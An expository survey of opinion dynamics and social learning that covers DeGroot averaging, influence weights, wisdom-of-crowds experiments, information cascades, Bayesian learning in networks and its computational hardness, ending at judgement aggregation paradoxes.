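Two conditions together guarantee that a group reaches a common figure. First, the network is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of attention leads from every agent to every other. Without this, two groups whose members listen only to their own group can disagree for ever. Second, the lengths of the closed loops of attention have no common divisor greater than one. Here A and B form a loop of length two, and A, C and B form one of length three. If C copied A instead of B, every loop would have even length, and the estimates would alternate between (30, 10, 10) and (10, 30, 30) for ever. In a strongly connected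 network, a single agent that gives some weight to its own estimate is enough to prevent this, because it forms a loop of length one.

The influence weights follow from T. Write them as a row s, so that the final figure is s · p(0). If the agents treated their estimates after one round as a fresh start, they would still end at the same figure. So s · p(0) = s · T · p(0) for every possible set of first estimates, which requires

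s = s · T.

The vector s is the left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue one, scaled so that its entries sum to one. An agent's influence is therefore the sum of its listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives the agent. For the three agents, s_A = s_B, s_C = ½s_A and s_B = ½s_A + s_C, so the influences of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With these weights, the average of 10, 20 and 40 is 20. B receives more attention than A in total (1.5 against 1), but they have equal influence because A has B's full attention and B is influential.

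If all links run both ways and agents weight their neighbours equally, an agent's influence weight is its number of neighbours divided by the total for all agents, as in the voter model. In the network of three hubs and many cliques of four, each hub has an influence weight of 1/10. Suppose the agents write their opinions as 0 and 1, average until they agree, and choose the option nearer the result. At p = 0.6 in a large group, the clique members contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 towards the correct option, and each hub that starts out right adds 0.1, so one such hub is enough to pass one half. The group therefore fails only when all three hubs start out wrong, and is right with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. With majority dynamics, by comparison, a huge group was no more accurate than its hubs, at 0.648.

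### When a large group is accurate

Golub and Jackson asked which networks bring a large group to the truth. In their model, each agent starts with a private signal between 0 and 1 that equals the truth plus an independent error with mean zero and variance above some fixed positive minimum. They let the estimates in each network settle first, and then let the number of agents grow. They proved that the group is accurate in the limit if and only if the largest influence weight goes to zero.

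The proof bounds the sum of the squared weights using the largest weight, s₁. Since the weights sum to one and none exceeds s₁, the sum of their squares is at most s₁. It is also at least s₁², the contribution of the most influential agent. If the signals have equal variance, the effective sample size therefore lies between 1/s₁ and 1/s₁². When s₁ goes to zero, the effective sample size grows without limit, so by Chebyshev's inequality the consensus estimate converges in probability to the truth. When s₁ never falls below 0.1, the effective sample size is at most 100, even with a billion agents.

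This requirement is milder than equal influence, which holds only if every agent receives a total weight of exactly one. The economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel had shown earlier that a group of fixed size makes the best use of its signals only under an exact condition of this kind, which almost any small change in the weights would break. If half of the agents have ten times as much influence as the other half, the effective sample size is about 0.6n, so the group wastes 40 per cent of its evidence but still converges to the truth as n grows. The theorem assumes that every agent starts with an unbiased signal, which an agent who knows nothing does not have.

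### Stars, prominent groups and chains

In a star network, the hub is linked to every other agent, and the other agents, called leaves, are linked only to the hub. Suppose the hub puts half its weight on itself and spreads the other half equally over the leaves, while each leaf puts half on itself and half on the hub. If h is the hub's influence weight, the leaves together have 1 − h, and the eigenvector equation for the hub is h = ½h + ½(1 − h). So h = ½ however many leaves there are. With n agents, the effective sample size is 4 − 4/n. It is always below 4, as in any group where one agent has half the influence. If the hub's signal is 10 units too high, a large group ends up about 5 units too high.

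A popular agent, such as the hub of a star, does little damage if the total weight it gives others is much larger than the weight each of them gives it. When each leaf gives the hub a weight of a and the hub gives the leaves a total weight of b, the hub's influence is a/(a + b). Reducing a does not help if b falls in proportion, so the hub's influence is still one half when both weights are only 0.01. If the leaves give the hub 0.01 and the hub gives them 0.5, its influence falls to about 0.02, and the effective sample size of a large star rises to about 2,600.

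The same reasoning applies to small groups. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everybody outside it gives it at least a fixed share α of their weight, directly or after several rounds. The eigenvector equation implies that the group's total influence is at least α times the influence of everyone else, and so at least α/(1 + α). If the group stays small while the society grows, the influence of at least one member does not shrink to zero, and the society is not accurate in the limit. For example, if everyone gives a total of a tenth of their weight to the same five columnists, those five have at least 1/11 of the influence. The effective sample size is then at most 605, even in a country of 100 million. Many local columnists with separate readerships do not cause this problem, as long as the readerships have some contact.

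An agent can also dominate without receiving much weight directly. Suppose agents stand in a line, and each gives three-quarters of its weight to the agent in front and one quarter to the agent behind. The first agent, with nobody in front, gives the three-quarters to itself. Each agent then has a third of the influence of the agent in front, so in a long line their shares of the influence are close to 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. The effective sample size is 2, yet the first agent receives a total weight of only 1.5, half of it from itself.

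Golub and Jackson give two conditions on T that together rule out all these cases. The first, balance, is that no small group receives weight from outsiders out of all proportion to the weight it gives them. "Small" means below a size limit that may grow arbitrarily slowly but must eventually pass every fixed number. The second, minimal out-dispersion, is that any fixed-size group above a certain size gives at least some minimum weight to every set of agents that makes up nearly the whole society. The line is balanced, but it fails the second condition because its front members give all their weight to one another and the next agent along. If both conditions hold, a small group cannot keep a large share of the influence. The many uninfluential agents give it too little weight to support that share, and the group cannot support it from within because it gives some of its own weight away. The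 conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Golub and Jackson acknowledge that they can be hard to check.

### Agreement can be fast and wrong

How quickly a group agrees depends on the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of T. Each round eventually multiplies disagreement by about this value, which is one half in the star. If the leaves' first estimates differ by up to 100 units, they differ by less than 0.1 after ten rounds. A million agents then agree almost perfectly on an estimate that is less accurate than the average of four signals.

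Suppose instead that each agent keeps 99 per cent of its weight on itself and spreads the rest equally over everybody. Disagreement takes 69 rounds to halve, but the group ends at the plain average of all signals. Golub and Jackson give two more cases. If everyone weights everyone equally, the group is accurate after one round. If everyone keeps 99 per cent on themselves and gives the rest to a single leader, the group is slow to agree and ends up wrong. How quickly a group agrees is therefore no guide to its accuracy. Networks that divide into inward-looking communities are slow to agree, but they can be accurate if influence is spread widely enough within and between the communities.

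### Counting the same signal twice

If the agents' signals are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate in the first round is an average that weights each signal by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Agents go wrong in the second round, when they apply the same weights again as if their neighbours' new estimates were also independent. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias".

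Suppose A, B, C and D each have a signal of equal precision. B and C each hear from A and average A's signal with their own. D then hears from B and C, but not from A. D knows that each of them has combined two signals, so D gives their estimates a weight of two each and its own signal a weight of one. Writing the signals as a, b, c and d, D's new estimate is

(2(a + b)/2 + 2(a + c)/2 + d)/5 = (2a + b + c + d)/5.

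D has counted A's signal twice because it arrived by two routes. If that signal is 10 units too high, D's estimate is 4 units too high, instead of the 2.5 that a plain average would give. D also becomes overconfident, because it believes its estimate rests on five signals when the effective sample size is about 3.6.

In a larger network, signals are repeated along every route at once. The (i, j) entry of Tᵗ is the sum, over all t-step routes by which j's signal can reach i, of the product of the weights along each route. The influence weights are the limits of these sums as t grows. Repetition therefore does little harm to a large group's estimate if it inflates most signals to a similar degree, but much harm if most of the routes lead back to a few agents.

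People do seem to make mistakes of this kind. In experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv, which Golub and Jackson cite, participants in three-person networks updated fairly well in some circumstances but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. These results do not show that people average their neighbours' estimates. In *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010) judged that there was not yet enough evidence to choose among the rules of thumb, and treated Bayesian reasoning as a useful benchmark for all of them.

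### A defence from limited memory

To correct for double counting, D would have to know who had spoken to whom and remember what each had said before. *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2017) studies agents who can't do this. Under its central assumption, imperfect recall, an agent treats its neighbours' current beliefs as containing everything worth knowing and ignores how they arrived at them. A belief here is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world.

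Molavi and colleagues prove that DeGroot's rule is the only one that satisfies three further conditions in addition to imperfect recall. Renaming the states must make no difference, a neighbour's greater confidence in a state must raise the agent's own, and the probability that an agent gives to one state must not depend on its neighbours' opinions about other states. If the last condition is replaced with the requirement that the relative odds of two states depend only on the neighbours' beliefs about those two, agents must average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. For example, if one neighbour gives a state a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.99, the plain average is about 0.75, but averaging log-odds gives about 0.91. On this defence, then, averaging is a reasonable rule for forgetful agents, but not the only one.

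Unlike Golub and Jackson's agents, theirs receive new private signals in every round. If the network is strongly connected and the signals together can distinguish the states, agents using either rule learn the truth in the long run, even in a network with a dominant hub. When each agent has only one signal, no later evidence arrives to correct the hub's errors. For agents to learn the truth, they must not stop listening to one another too quickly, and an agent whose neighbours all hold the same belief must adopt that belief. In a broad class of rules, agents who become more extreme than their unanimous neighbours give too much weight to early evidence and may become certain of something false, while agents who become less extreme never become certain at all.

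### Agents who stay anchored

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, agents never entirely give up their first estimates. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, write the rule as

new estimate = λ × (weighted average of neighbours' estimates) + (1 − λ) × first estimate,

where λ, the agent's susceptibility, lies between zero and one and may differ between agents. At λ = 1 this is DeGroot averaging, and at λ = 0 the agent ignores everyone. In between, disagreement usually persists however long the agents talk.

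The star shows how anchoring affects accuracy. If everyone has λ = ½ and the weights are the same as before, the hub's estimate settles at three-quarters of its own signal plus one quarter of the leaves' average signal. The average of the leaves' estimates settles at one quarter of the hub's signal plus three-quarters of the leaves' average signal. Anchoring therefore reduces the hub's influence on the group average from one half to one quarter. For a very large star in which each signal has error variance v, the error variances are as follows.

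| | A single leaf's estimate | The average of all estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | v | almost 0 |
| After averaging without anchors | 0.25v | 0.25v |
| After averaging with λ = ½ | 0.51v | 0.06v |

Anchoring makes the group's average more accurate but its members less accurate. Discussion of either kind makes the leaves more accurate and the average less accurate. Whether influence improves accuracy can therefore depend on whose accuracy one measures, which also matters in experiments with people.

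### Experiments with people

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve, to estimate six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They sat in separate cubicles and could not talk.

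When students in an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues saw other people's estimates, the spread of opinion fell greatly but the group's error did not fall significantly, so their closer agreement was not a sign of greater accuracy. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this with a score that is six when the truth lies in the middle of the twelve estimates and zero when it lies outside them all. Seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one point. It also left the students more confident than those who had not seen any.

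*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, first published in 2017, which found that influence could also improve the group's estimate. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of sweets in a jar. In each of 13 trials, 40 people formed a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, and another 40 formed a centralised one, where one randomly chosen person had far more links than anyone else. People in the networks gave one estimate alone, then revised it twice after seeing their neighbours' average. The other 320 people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

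In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent and the average individual error by 23 per cent. The error of the group's mean fell by 10 per cent, and that of its median by 12 per cent. Among people working alone, neither the mean nor the median improved significantly. Plain averaging with equal influence would have left the mean unchanged. Becker's explanation for the improvement is that people with more accurate first estimates revised them less, which gave them more influence. Groups in which this tendency was stronger improved more, with a correlation of 0.71. The mean would presumably become less accurate on a question where the people who are most mistaken are also the most sure of themselves, and so revise least.

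In the centralised networks, the group followed the person at the centre. The group's later movement had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between that person's first estimate and the group's. The group became more accurate if the central person's estimate lay on the same side of the group's estimate as the truth, and less accurate otherwise. Golub and Jackson's star network would behave the same way, although the experiment can't test what happens as groups grow without limit.

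Lorenz's groups had no hub either, so the two experiments conflict on whether influence without a hub improves the group's estimate. Sample size probably explains part of the conflict. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 groups of twelve in each condition, which Becker calculates was too few to detect the expected improvement. Lorenz and colleagues did notice a slight fall in the group's error, especially where students saw the average.

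They also measured something different. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, build on an identity that Lorenz and colleagues quote too: the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates. It follows that

change in individual error = change in group error + change in variance.

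If opinions move closer together while the group's error stays the same, individuals must on average have become more accurate. Becker cites a reanalysis by Farrell that found this in the Zurich data. Reduced diversity therefore does not by itself make estimates less accurate. The remaining problem in the Zurich results is that people became more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not get much better.

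Whether averaging helps also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulation to argue that influence has no general effect, good or bad, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. Guesses about large numbers are often very lopsided. When the Zurich students were asked how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, their median answer was 170, but a few extremely high guesses raised the mean to 838. The true number was 198. Showing such a group its mean pulls the low guesses upwards, which brings many of them closer to the truth.

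With estimates like these, a hub can make the group more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) models a group in which one random member gets a share ω of the influence and the rest is divided equally among all members. If ω is one third and that member gives the median answer of 170, the group's estimate of the murders falls from 838 to about 615. In data from four experiments with 2,885 participants, centralised influence gave smaller errors when the first estimates had a long upper tail, and decentralised influence did so when they had no such tail. The analysis assumes that any discussion makes influence more unequal than it was in the first average, which the researchers could not observe directly. Taking the median of the first estimates would have corrected for wild guesses better than a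 hub, giving 170. The result doesn't contradict Golub and Jackson's theorem, because that theorem assumes signals that are correct on average.

Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, covering 2,236 cases of one group answering one question. The spread of opinion fell in 90 per cent of these cases. When a group's estimate improved, individuals who revised their own estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse. This was usually true even when the group's estimate did not improve, but in centralised networks where the group's estimate got worse, people who revised were no more likely to improve than chance would predict. The most accurate people also benefited.

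## Why can careful reasoners still copy one another into error?

In majority dynamics and DeGroot averaging, agents follow a fixed rule even when it leads them to count the same evidence many times. Agents who worked out exactly what their neighbours' behaviour reveals would avoid that mistake. But in 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that such agents can still all settle on the wrong answer, even when their combined evidence is more than enough to find the right one.

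In these models, agents act one at a time, once each. An agent sees its own private signal and everyone's earlier actions, but not the signals behind those actions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, begins with the simplest version. Two options are equally likely to be right, and each agent's signal is independently right with the same probability p. Each agent chooses whichever option is more probable given all it has seen.

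### A lead of two

Let p be 0.7, and suppose that an agent follows its own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced. The first agent has only its own signal, so its action reveals that signal. The second agent then knows two signals, which either agree or cancel out, so it follows its own signal either way. If the first two agents choose the same option, the third knows of two signals in favour of that option. A contrary signal would cancel only one of them, leaving the third agent 70 per cent sure that the others are right. It therefore copies them whatever its signal, and its action reveals nothing about that signal. The fourth agent has no more evidence than the third had, so it copies too, as does everyone after it. This is an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each agent rationally ignores its private signal and copies earlier agents.

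If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel and the next two start afresh. Any such pair is right with probability 0.49, wrong with probability 0.09 and split with probability 0.42. The first pair to agree starts the cascade, so the cascade is wrong with probability

0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.155.

On average, only about 3.4 agents act on their own signals before a cascade begins, and the chance that ten agents act without starting one is about 1.3 per cent. Accuracy does not improve as more agents follow, so the millionth agent is right 84.5 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a majority of five independent voters with equally accurate signals. A majority of 101 such voters would be wrong about 13 times in a million.

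Copying is reasonable for each of these agents because it raises the agent's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.845. But it also hides the agent's own signal from everyone who acts later. If the first hundred agents had ignored one another, later agents could have counted their actions and would almost never have been wrong.

The result is worse if agents toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The second agent may then agree with the first by luck, but the third still has reason to copy them. By the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues give, the cascade is wrong 24.7 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than the 30 per cent error rate of an agent who sees no one else's choice. A second agent who slightly overrated its own signal would follow that signal instead of tossing a coin, and this overconfidence would make all later agents more accurate.

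Better information can also make agents less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent's signal is right with probability 0.71 instead of 0.7. The second agent now defers to the first even when their signals conflict, so the cascade starts at once and everybody is right with probability 0.71 instead of 0.845. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an old precaution against this from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from least to most senior.

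Cascades are also fragile. Even a cascade of a million agents rests on a lead of two signals. If someone publishes one contrary signal of ordinary quality, the lead falls to one, and the next agent goes back to following its own signal. Rational agents know this, so a long run of identical actions makes them no more confident than the first two did.

### Signals strong enough to break ranks

The cascade depends on signals having limited strength. An agent takes the odds implied by earlier actions and multiplies them by the odds implied by its own signal. At p = 0.7, a signal multiplies the odds by either 7/3 or 3/7. A lead of two puts the odds at 49/9, so no single signal can reverse them.

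An agent's private belief is the probability it would assign to an option based only on its own signal. Private beliefs are bounded if, for some ε above zero, they always lie between ε and 1 − ε. They are unbounded if signals can bring them arbitrarily close to both zero and one. For example, suppose the signal is a number s between 0 and 1. If its density is 1/2 + s when option 1 is correct and 3/2 − s when option 0 is correct, the odds for either option never exceed three to one, so private beliefs are bounded. If the densities are instead 2s and 2 − 2s, the odds for option 1 are s/(1 − s), which can take any positive value, so private beliefs are unbounded.

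In 2000, Smith and Sørensen proved that when everyone sees all earlier actions, the probability that the nth agent is right approaches one as n grows if private beliefs are unbounded, but not if they are bounded. In the bounded case, once the odds from earlier actions exceed those of the strongest possible signal, later agents' signals no longer affect what they do. (With some bounded signals the odds only approach this limit, but learning still stalls.) For the unbounded case, suppose that the public evidence settled short of certainty. Every later agent would then have some fixed chance of receiving a signal strong enough to make them act against it, and that chance would depend on which option was correct. Observers would therefore keep gaining evidence and become certain, which contradicts the assumption.

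Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that no data could distinguish signals that are never very strong from signals that are very strong only extremely rarely. The theorem's sharp division between these two cases therefore matters less in practice than it seems to, and much depends on how often strong signals occur.

### Which networks keep evidence moving?

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) extended the theory to agents who see only some of their predecessors. The links between agents may be random. Each agent knows its own neighbours and the probability of every other link, but not which of those other links formed.

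Their central condition is expanding observations. It holds if, for every fixed number K, the chance that an agent sees nobody later than the Kth agent goes to zero for later and later agents. It fails if everyone sees only the first ten agents, because nobody then has more than eleven signals' worth of evidence. It also fails if the nth agent sees each predecessor with probability 3/(n − 1). Agents then see three predecessors on average, but even very late agents have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing nobody. If the probability of seeing each predecessor instead falls as 1/(n − 1)^C with C below one, the chance of seeing nobody goes to zero and the condition holds.

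Late agents become accurate in the limit only if the network has expanding observations, and they always do if private beliefs are also unbounded. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the second result by comparing an agent with its most accurate neighbour. The agent can do at least as well by copying that neighbour, and with unbounded beliefs it can do better, because its own signal is occasionally strong enough to correct the neighbour.

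A chain in which each agent sees only the one before it shows how the improvements add up. Take signals with densities 2s and 2 − 2s. The first agent is right with probability 3/4. If an agent's predecessor is right with probability a, the agent should copy it unless its own signal gives the predecessor's choice a probability below 1 − a. Its accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)².

The second agent is right with probability 13/16 (0.81), the third with probability 0.85, and the hundredth with probability 0.99. Accuracy approaches one slowly, whereas an agent who could see all hundred signals would almost never be wrong.

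The condition can hold even when some agents are very prominent. For example, observations still expand if everyone sees the first agent and one random predecessor. Rational agents account for the first agent's influence on that predecessor, whereas agents who use DeGroot averaging do not.

When private beliefs are bounded, learning fails on most familiar networks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for agents who see all their predecessors, at most one, or a limited number that always includes recent ones. Learning succeeds, however, if the nth agent sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees all predecessors. The agents who see nobody act on their own signals, so they keep adding new evidence, yet they become so rare that the typical late agent is almost always right. This learning is also slow, because on average only about 7 of the first thousand agents act alone, and about 14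 of the first million.

Hubs can play a similar role. *On social networks that support learning* (Arieli, Sandomirskiy and Smorodinsky, 2020) describes a network, first studied by Bahar and colleagues, in which many "commoners" are linked only to a smaller number of "celebrities", and all of them act in random order. With 10,000 commoners and 99 celebrities, about 100 commoners act before the first celebrity does. These commoners see nobody else's choice, so the first celebrity can draw on about 100 independent signals and is very likely to be right. The remaining commoners then learn from the celebrities. If the celebrities take no part in a decision, each commoner has only its own signal. Arieli and colleagues also construct networks without hubs, based on expanders, in which agents become accurate even if a majority stay out of the decision.

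### Do more links help?

An extra link can't make the agent who gains it less accurate, because that agent can ignore what it sees. But the link can change what others infer from that agent's action. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can help or hurt, and that three agents are enough for either effect.

In their first example, signals are right 90 per cent of the time, agents choose option 0 in a tie, and the third agent sees the other two. If the second agent cannot see the first, the third agent has the equivalent of three independent signals and is right with probability 0.972. If the second agent can see the first, it chooses option 1 only when both signals favour it. Whenever the first agent chooses 0, the second does too, so the third learns nothing from the second's choice. The third agent's accuracy falls to 0.936. Noguchi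 and colleagues call this the responsiveness effect, because actions respond less to private signals when agents can watch one another. The loss appears in so small a group because of the rule for ties. If agents follow their own signals in a tie, it appears only from the fifth agent onwards.

Their second example adds a signal that proves option 1 correct. When option 1 is correct, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of receiving this proof, an 80 per cent chance of receiving weak evidence for option 1, and a 10 per cent chance of receiving evidence against it. When option 0 is correct, the chances are 60 per cent for the weak evidence and 40 per cent for the evidence against option 1. If the first agent chooses 0 and the second, having seen this, chooses 1, the third can infer that the second has proof, because weak evidence would not have been enough to overturn the first agent's choice.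 Without the link between the first two agents, the second would choose 1 with either proof or weak evidence. This overturning effect raises the third agent's accuracy only slightly, from 76.6 to 77.1 per cent.

Noguchi and colleagues prove that if the last agent sees everyone, any single link between two earlier agents can make the last agent more or less accurate, depending on the combination of signals and prior beliefs.

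They also study groups in which the first M agents act alone and all later agents see every earlier choice. The value of M that makes the last agent most accurate depends on the signals, each of which is conclusive with probability ε and otherwise right with probability p. At p = 0.7, if more than about 32 per cent of signals are conclusive, the last agent is most accurate when everyone sees all earlier choices. If fewer than about 12 per cent are conclusive, the last agent in any group with an odd number of members is most accurate when all the others act alone. In between, the best number of isolated agents stops growing once the group is large enough. These comparisons consider only the last agent's accuracy, and the isolated agents give up some of their own to improve it.

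### Agents who take copies for independent evidence

All the agents in the models above know who might have copied whom, and correct for it. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) instead studies naive agents, who assume that each neighbour acted on its private signal alone. The agents act in turn, and each states the probability it gives to one option, so later agents can see exactly how confident it is.

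A naive agent adds the log-odds that its neighbours have stated to the log-odds of its own signal. If each agent in a line sees all the earlier ones, the second agent counts the first signal once. The third counts it twice, directly and through the second agent, and the fourth counts it four times. Far down the line, the first agent has 1/2 of the influence, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. With normally distributed signals, the effective sample size approaches 1/(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 3 as the line grows, while the agents become ever more certain.

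Weaker links reduce the problem. If each agent adds only a fraction q of its neighbours' log-odds, the same calculation gives an effective sample size of 1 + 2/q, which is 3.7 for q = 3/4 and 9 for q = 1/4. Dasaratha and He prove that, in this model, a group is more likely to become convinced of the wrong answer when it has more links or when two separate communities within it become better connected. With rational agents and unbounded signals, neither change would alter the eventual outcome.

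*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) tested the prediction about links. The study recruited 1,040 people online and placed them in lines of 40, with 130 sparse and 130 dense networks. Participants guessed which of two options was correct and earned 25 cents for each right answer. They saw each earlier guess with probability 1/4 in the sparse networks and 3/4 in the dense ones. They knew these probabilities, but not who had seen whom. Someone who used only their own private signal would have been right 69.2 per cent of the time.

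Before collecting data, Dasaratha and He committed to judging the networks by the last eight people in each line. These people beat the private signal by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse networks but by only 4.1 in the dense ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. More links did help in a follow-up with 624 people, where the first 32 in each line saw nobody else's guess, so the guesses that later people saw were independent of one another given the correct answer.

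| Accuracy of the later participants | Sparse (1/4) | Dense (3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours had seen others' guesses | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Neighbours had seen nobody | 68.2% | 72.5% |

The reversal is good evidence that people did badly in the dense networks because they overlooked the copying, not because they had too many guesses to look at. Rational agents late in the line would have been right at least 97 per cent of the time in the dense networks, so sparser ones could not have helped them much. The naive model predicts accuracy of about 88 per cent in the sparse networks and 78 per cent in the dense ones, which ranks them correctly but overestimates both. One reason is that people trusted their own signals more than the model assumes, and went against them only 37 per cent as often as it predicts. Earlier in the line, between the tenth and twentieth positions, people were slightly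 more accurate in the dense networks, and Dasaratha and He found no significant difference over all 40 positions.

### Agents who act again and again

An agent who acts only once can't correct a mistake. In *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014), each agent receives a new private signal in every round, chooses the option that seems more probable, and then sees what everyone else chose. Its own signals would eventually reveal the truth even if it never saw the others' choices, so cascades can't last forever. The important question is how fast the agents learn.

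A lone agent's probability of error after t rounds falls roughly as e^(−rt), where r depends on the quality of the signals. If n agents share all their signals, it falls as e^(−nrt), so doubling the group doubles the speed of learning. If they see only one another's actions, the speed of learning has a limit, however many agents there are. For normally distributed signals, the error falls no faster than e^(−4rt), so four agents who share their signals eventually do better than a million who see only one another's actions.

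Careful reasoners can copy one another into error because a wrong consensus can form by chance in the first rounds. An agent breaks from it only if their private evidence is strong enough to outweigh everyone else's actions, and each round without dissent makes the consensus look better supported. Harel and colleagues prove that if all agents choose wrongly for long enough, then with probability approaching one, each agent's own signals strongly favour the correct option, but each still goes along with the group because the others do.

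Suppose a group's combined signals carry the same amount of information each round whatever its size, so each member of a larger group knows less. Harel and colleagues show that over any fixed number of rounds, a large enough group will almost certainly keep to the majority choice of the first round. If the pooled evidence from one round would be right 84 per cent of the time, that first majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. After nine rounds, the pooled evidence would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a large enough group would almost certainly still be following the first-round majority.

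Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, ran a similar game with 606 students. In each of 20 rounds, the students guessed the main colour of an urn, then drew a ball that matched the main colour 60 per cent of the time. Students who saw others' guesses, but not their draws, learned faster than students on their own. Under this condition, however, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When students saw all guesses and all draws, the larger groups were right about 10 per cent more often. These results fit the theory loosely, since the theorem concerns the long run. In a simulation of perfectly rational players who see only guesses, groups of eight are right 90 per cent of the time in the last round, and groups of four 86 per cent.

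Students who saw both everybody's draws and others' guesses were right about 5 per cent more often than those who saw only the draws. One would not expect this of careful reasoners, because the guesses told them nothing about the urn that they couldn't learn from the draws. Agranov and colleagues found that students relied on others mainly when the tally of colours was close, which is also where they made most mistakes by themselves. In those cases, seeing the guesses raised the share of students who chose the majority colour from 73 to 79 per cent. Imitation can evidently correct errors of reasoning as well as spread errors caused by misleading evidence. It helped here because everyone could still see the draws, so no signal was lost.

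### How hard is it to reason correctly?

In a single line with equally good signals, a rational agent only has to count. Other networks require much subtler reasoning. Acemoglu and colleagues describe eight agents with the same signals as in the chain above. The second to seventh agents each see only the first, and the eighth sees all seven. Suppose the first four agents choose option 0 and the next three choose option 1. The eighth agent should then be 96 per cent sure that option 1 is correct, even though most agents chose option 0. The others who chose 0 may have just followed the first agent, but those who chose 1 needed strong signals to go against it. If the first agent had chosen 1 and the other six had acted the same, option 1 would have one more vote, yet the eighth agent should be 96 per cent sure of option 0.

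In larger networks there may be no practical method. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard*, consider agents who each receive one signal and then repeatedly tell their neighbours which option they think more probable. An agent's first announcement repeats its own signal, and its second combines that signal with its neighbours'. From the third onwards, working out the right announcement is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

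The proof turns one of those problems, vertex cover, into a question about a group's opinions. A vertex cover is a set of points in a network that touches every link. It is NP-hard to tell networks that have a cover with 85 per cent of their points from networks in which every cover needs 99.9 per cent. Hązła and colleagues convert any such network into a group of agents, one of whom should be almost certain of option 1 in the first case and almost certain of option 0 in the second. Even a rough approximation of that agent's belief would distinguish the two cases, so finding one is also NP-hard in general. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) strengthens the result to PSPACE-hardness. The class PSPACE includes every problem in NP and probably much harder ones.

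An agent could list every combination of signals the group might have received and rule out those that don't fit what it has heard. With 40 agents and two possible signals each, the list has about a trillion combinations, and each further agent doubles it. Hązła and colleagues note that their result concerns the worst case and does not show that hard networks are common. They also give a fast method for transitive networks, in which an agent sees everyone its neighbours see. Theorems about rational agents are therefore most believable as descriptions of behaviour where the overlaps between sources are easy to see. In a tangled network, real agents have to use a simpler rule, and the guarantee that they will become accurate no longer applies.

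## What happens when rankings, linked judgements or voting plans spread?

The groups in the models so far were all looking for a correct answer, so one could judge diffusion by its accuracy. When people choose a restaurant or a president, there may be no correct answer. Theorists instead ask whether opinions ever settle, whether each agent's opinions are consistent with one another, and whether the result reflects what people wanted at the start. When an opinion is more than a single yes or no, diffusion can fail any of these tests, even if every agent starts with a sensible view and then only follows the majority.

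### Judgements that depend on one another

Botan (2016), in *Propositional Opinion Diffusion with Constraints*, describes a hiring committee that must judge whether a candidate has suitable education (p), has suitable experience (q) and should get the job (r). Suppose everyone accepts that r is true exactly when both p and q are true. A follower on the committee hears from three colleagues.

| | Education (p) | Experience (q) | Job (p and q) |
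|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Colleague 2 | yes | no | no |
| Colleague 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each colleague is consistent, but a follower who copies the majority on each issue will believe that the candidate has both qualifications and should not get the job. *Iterative Judgment Aggregation* (2016) presents this "doctrinal paradox" as the standard example in the study of collective judgements. In an ordinary vote only the group's decision is inconsistent, whereas in diffusion an individual holds the inconsistent opinion and may pass it on. *Liquid Democracy* (2016) points out that agents who copy trusted people issue by issue can also contradict themselves. No majority is needed, since the follower would reach the same contradiction by copying colleague 1 on p, colleague 3 on q and colleague 2 on r.

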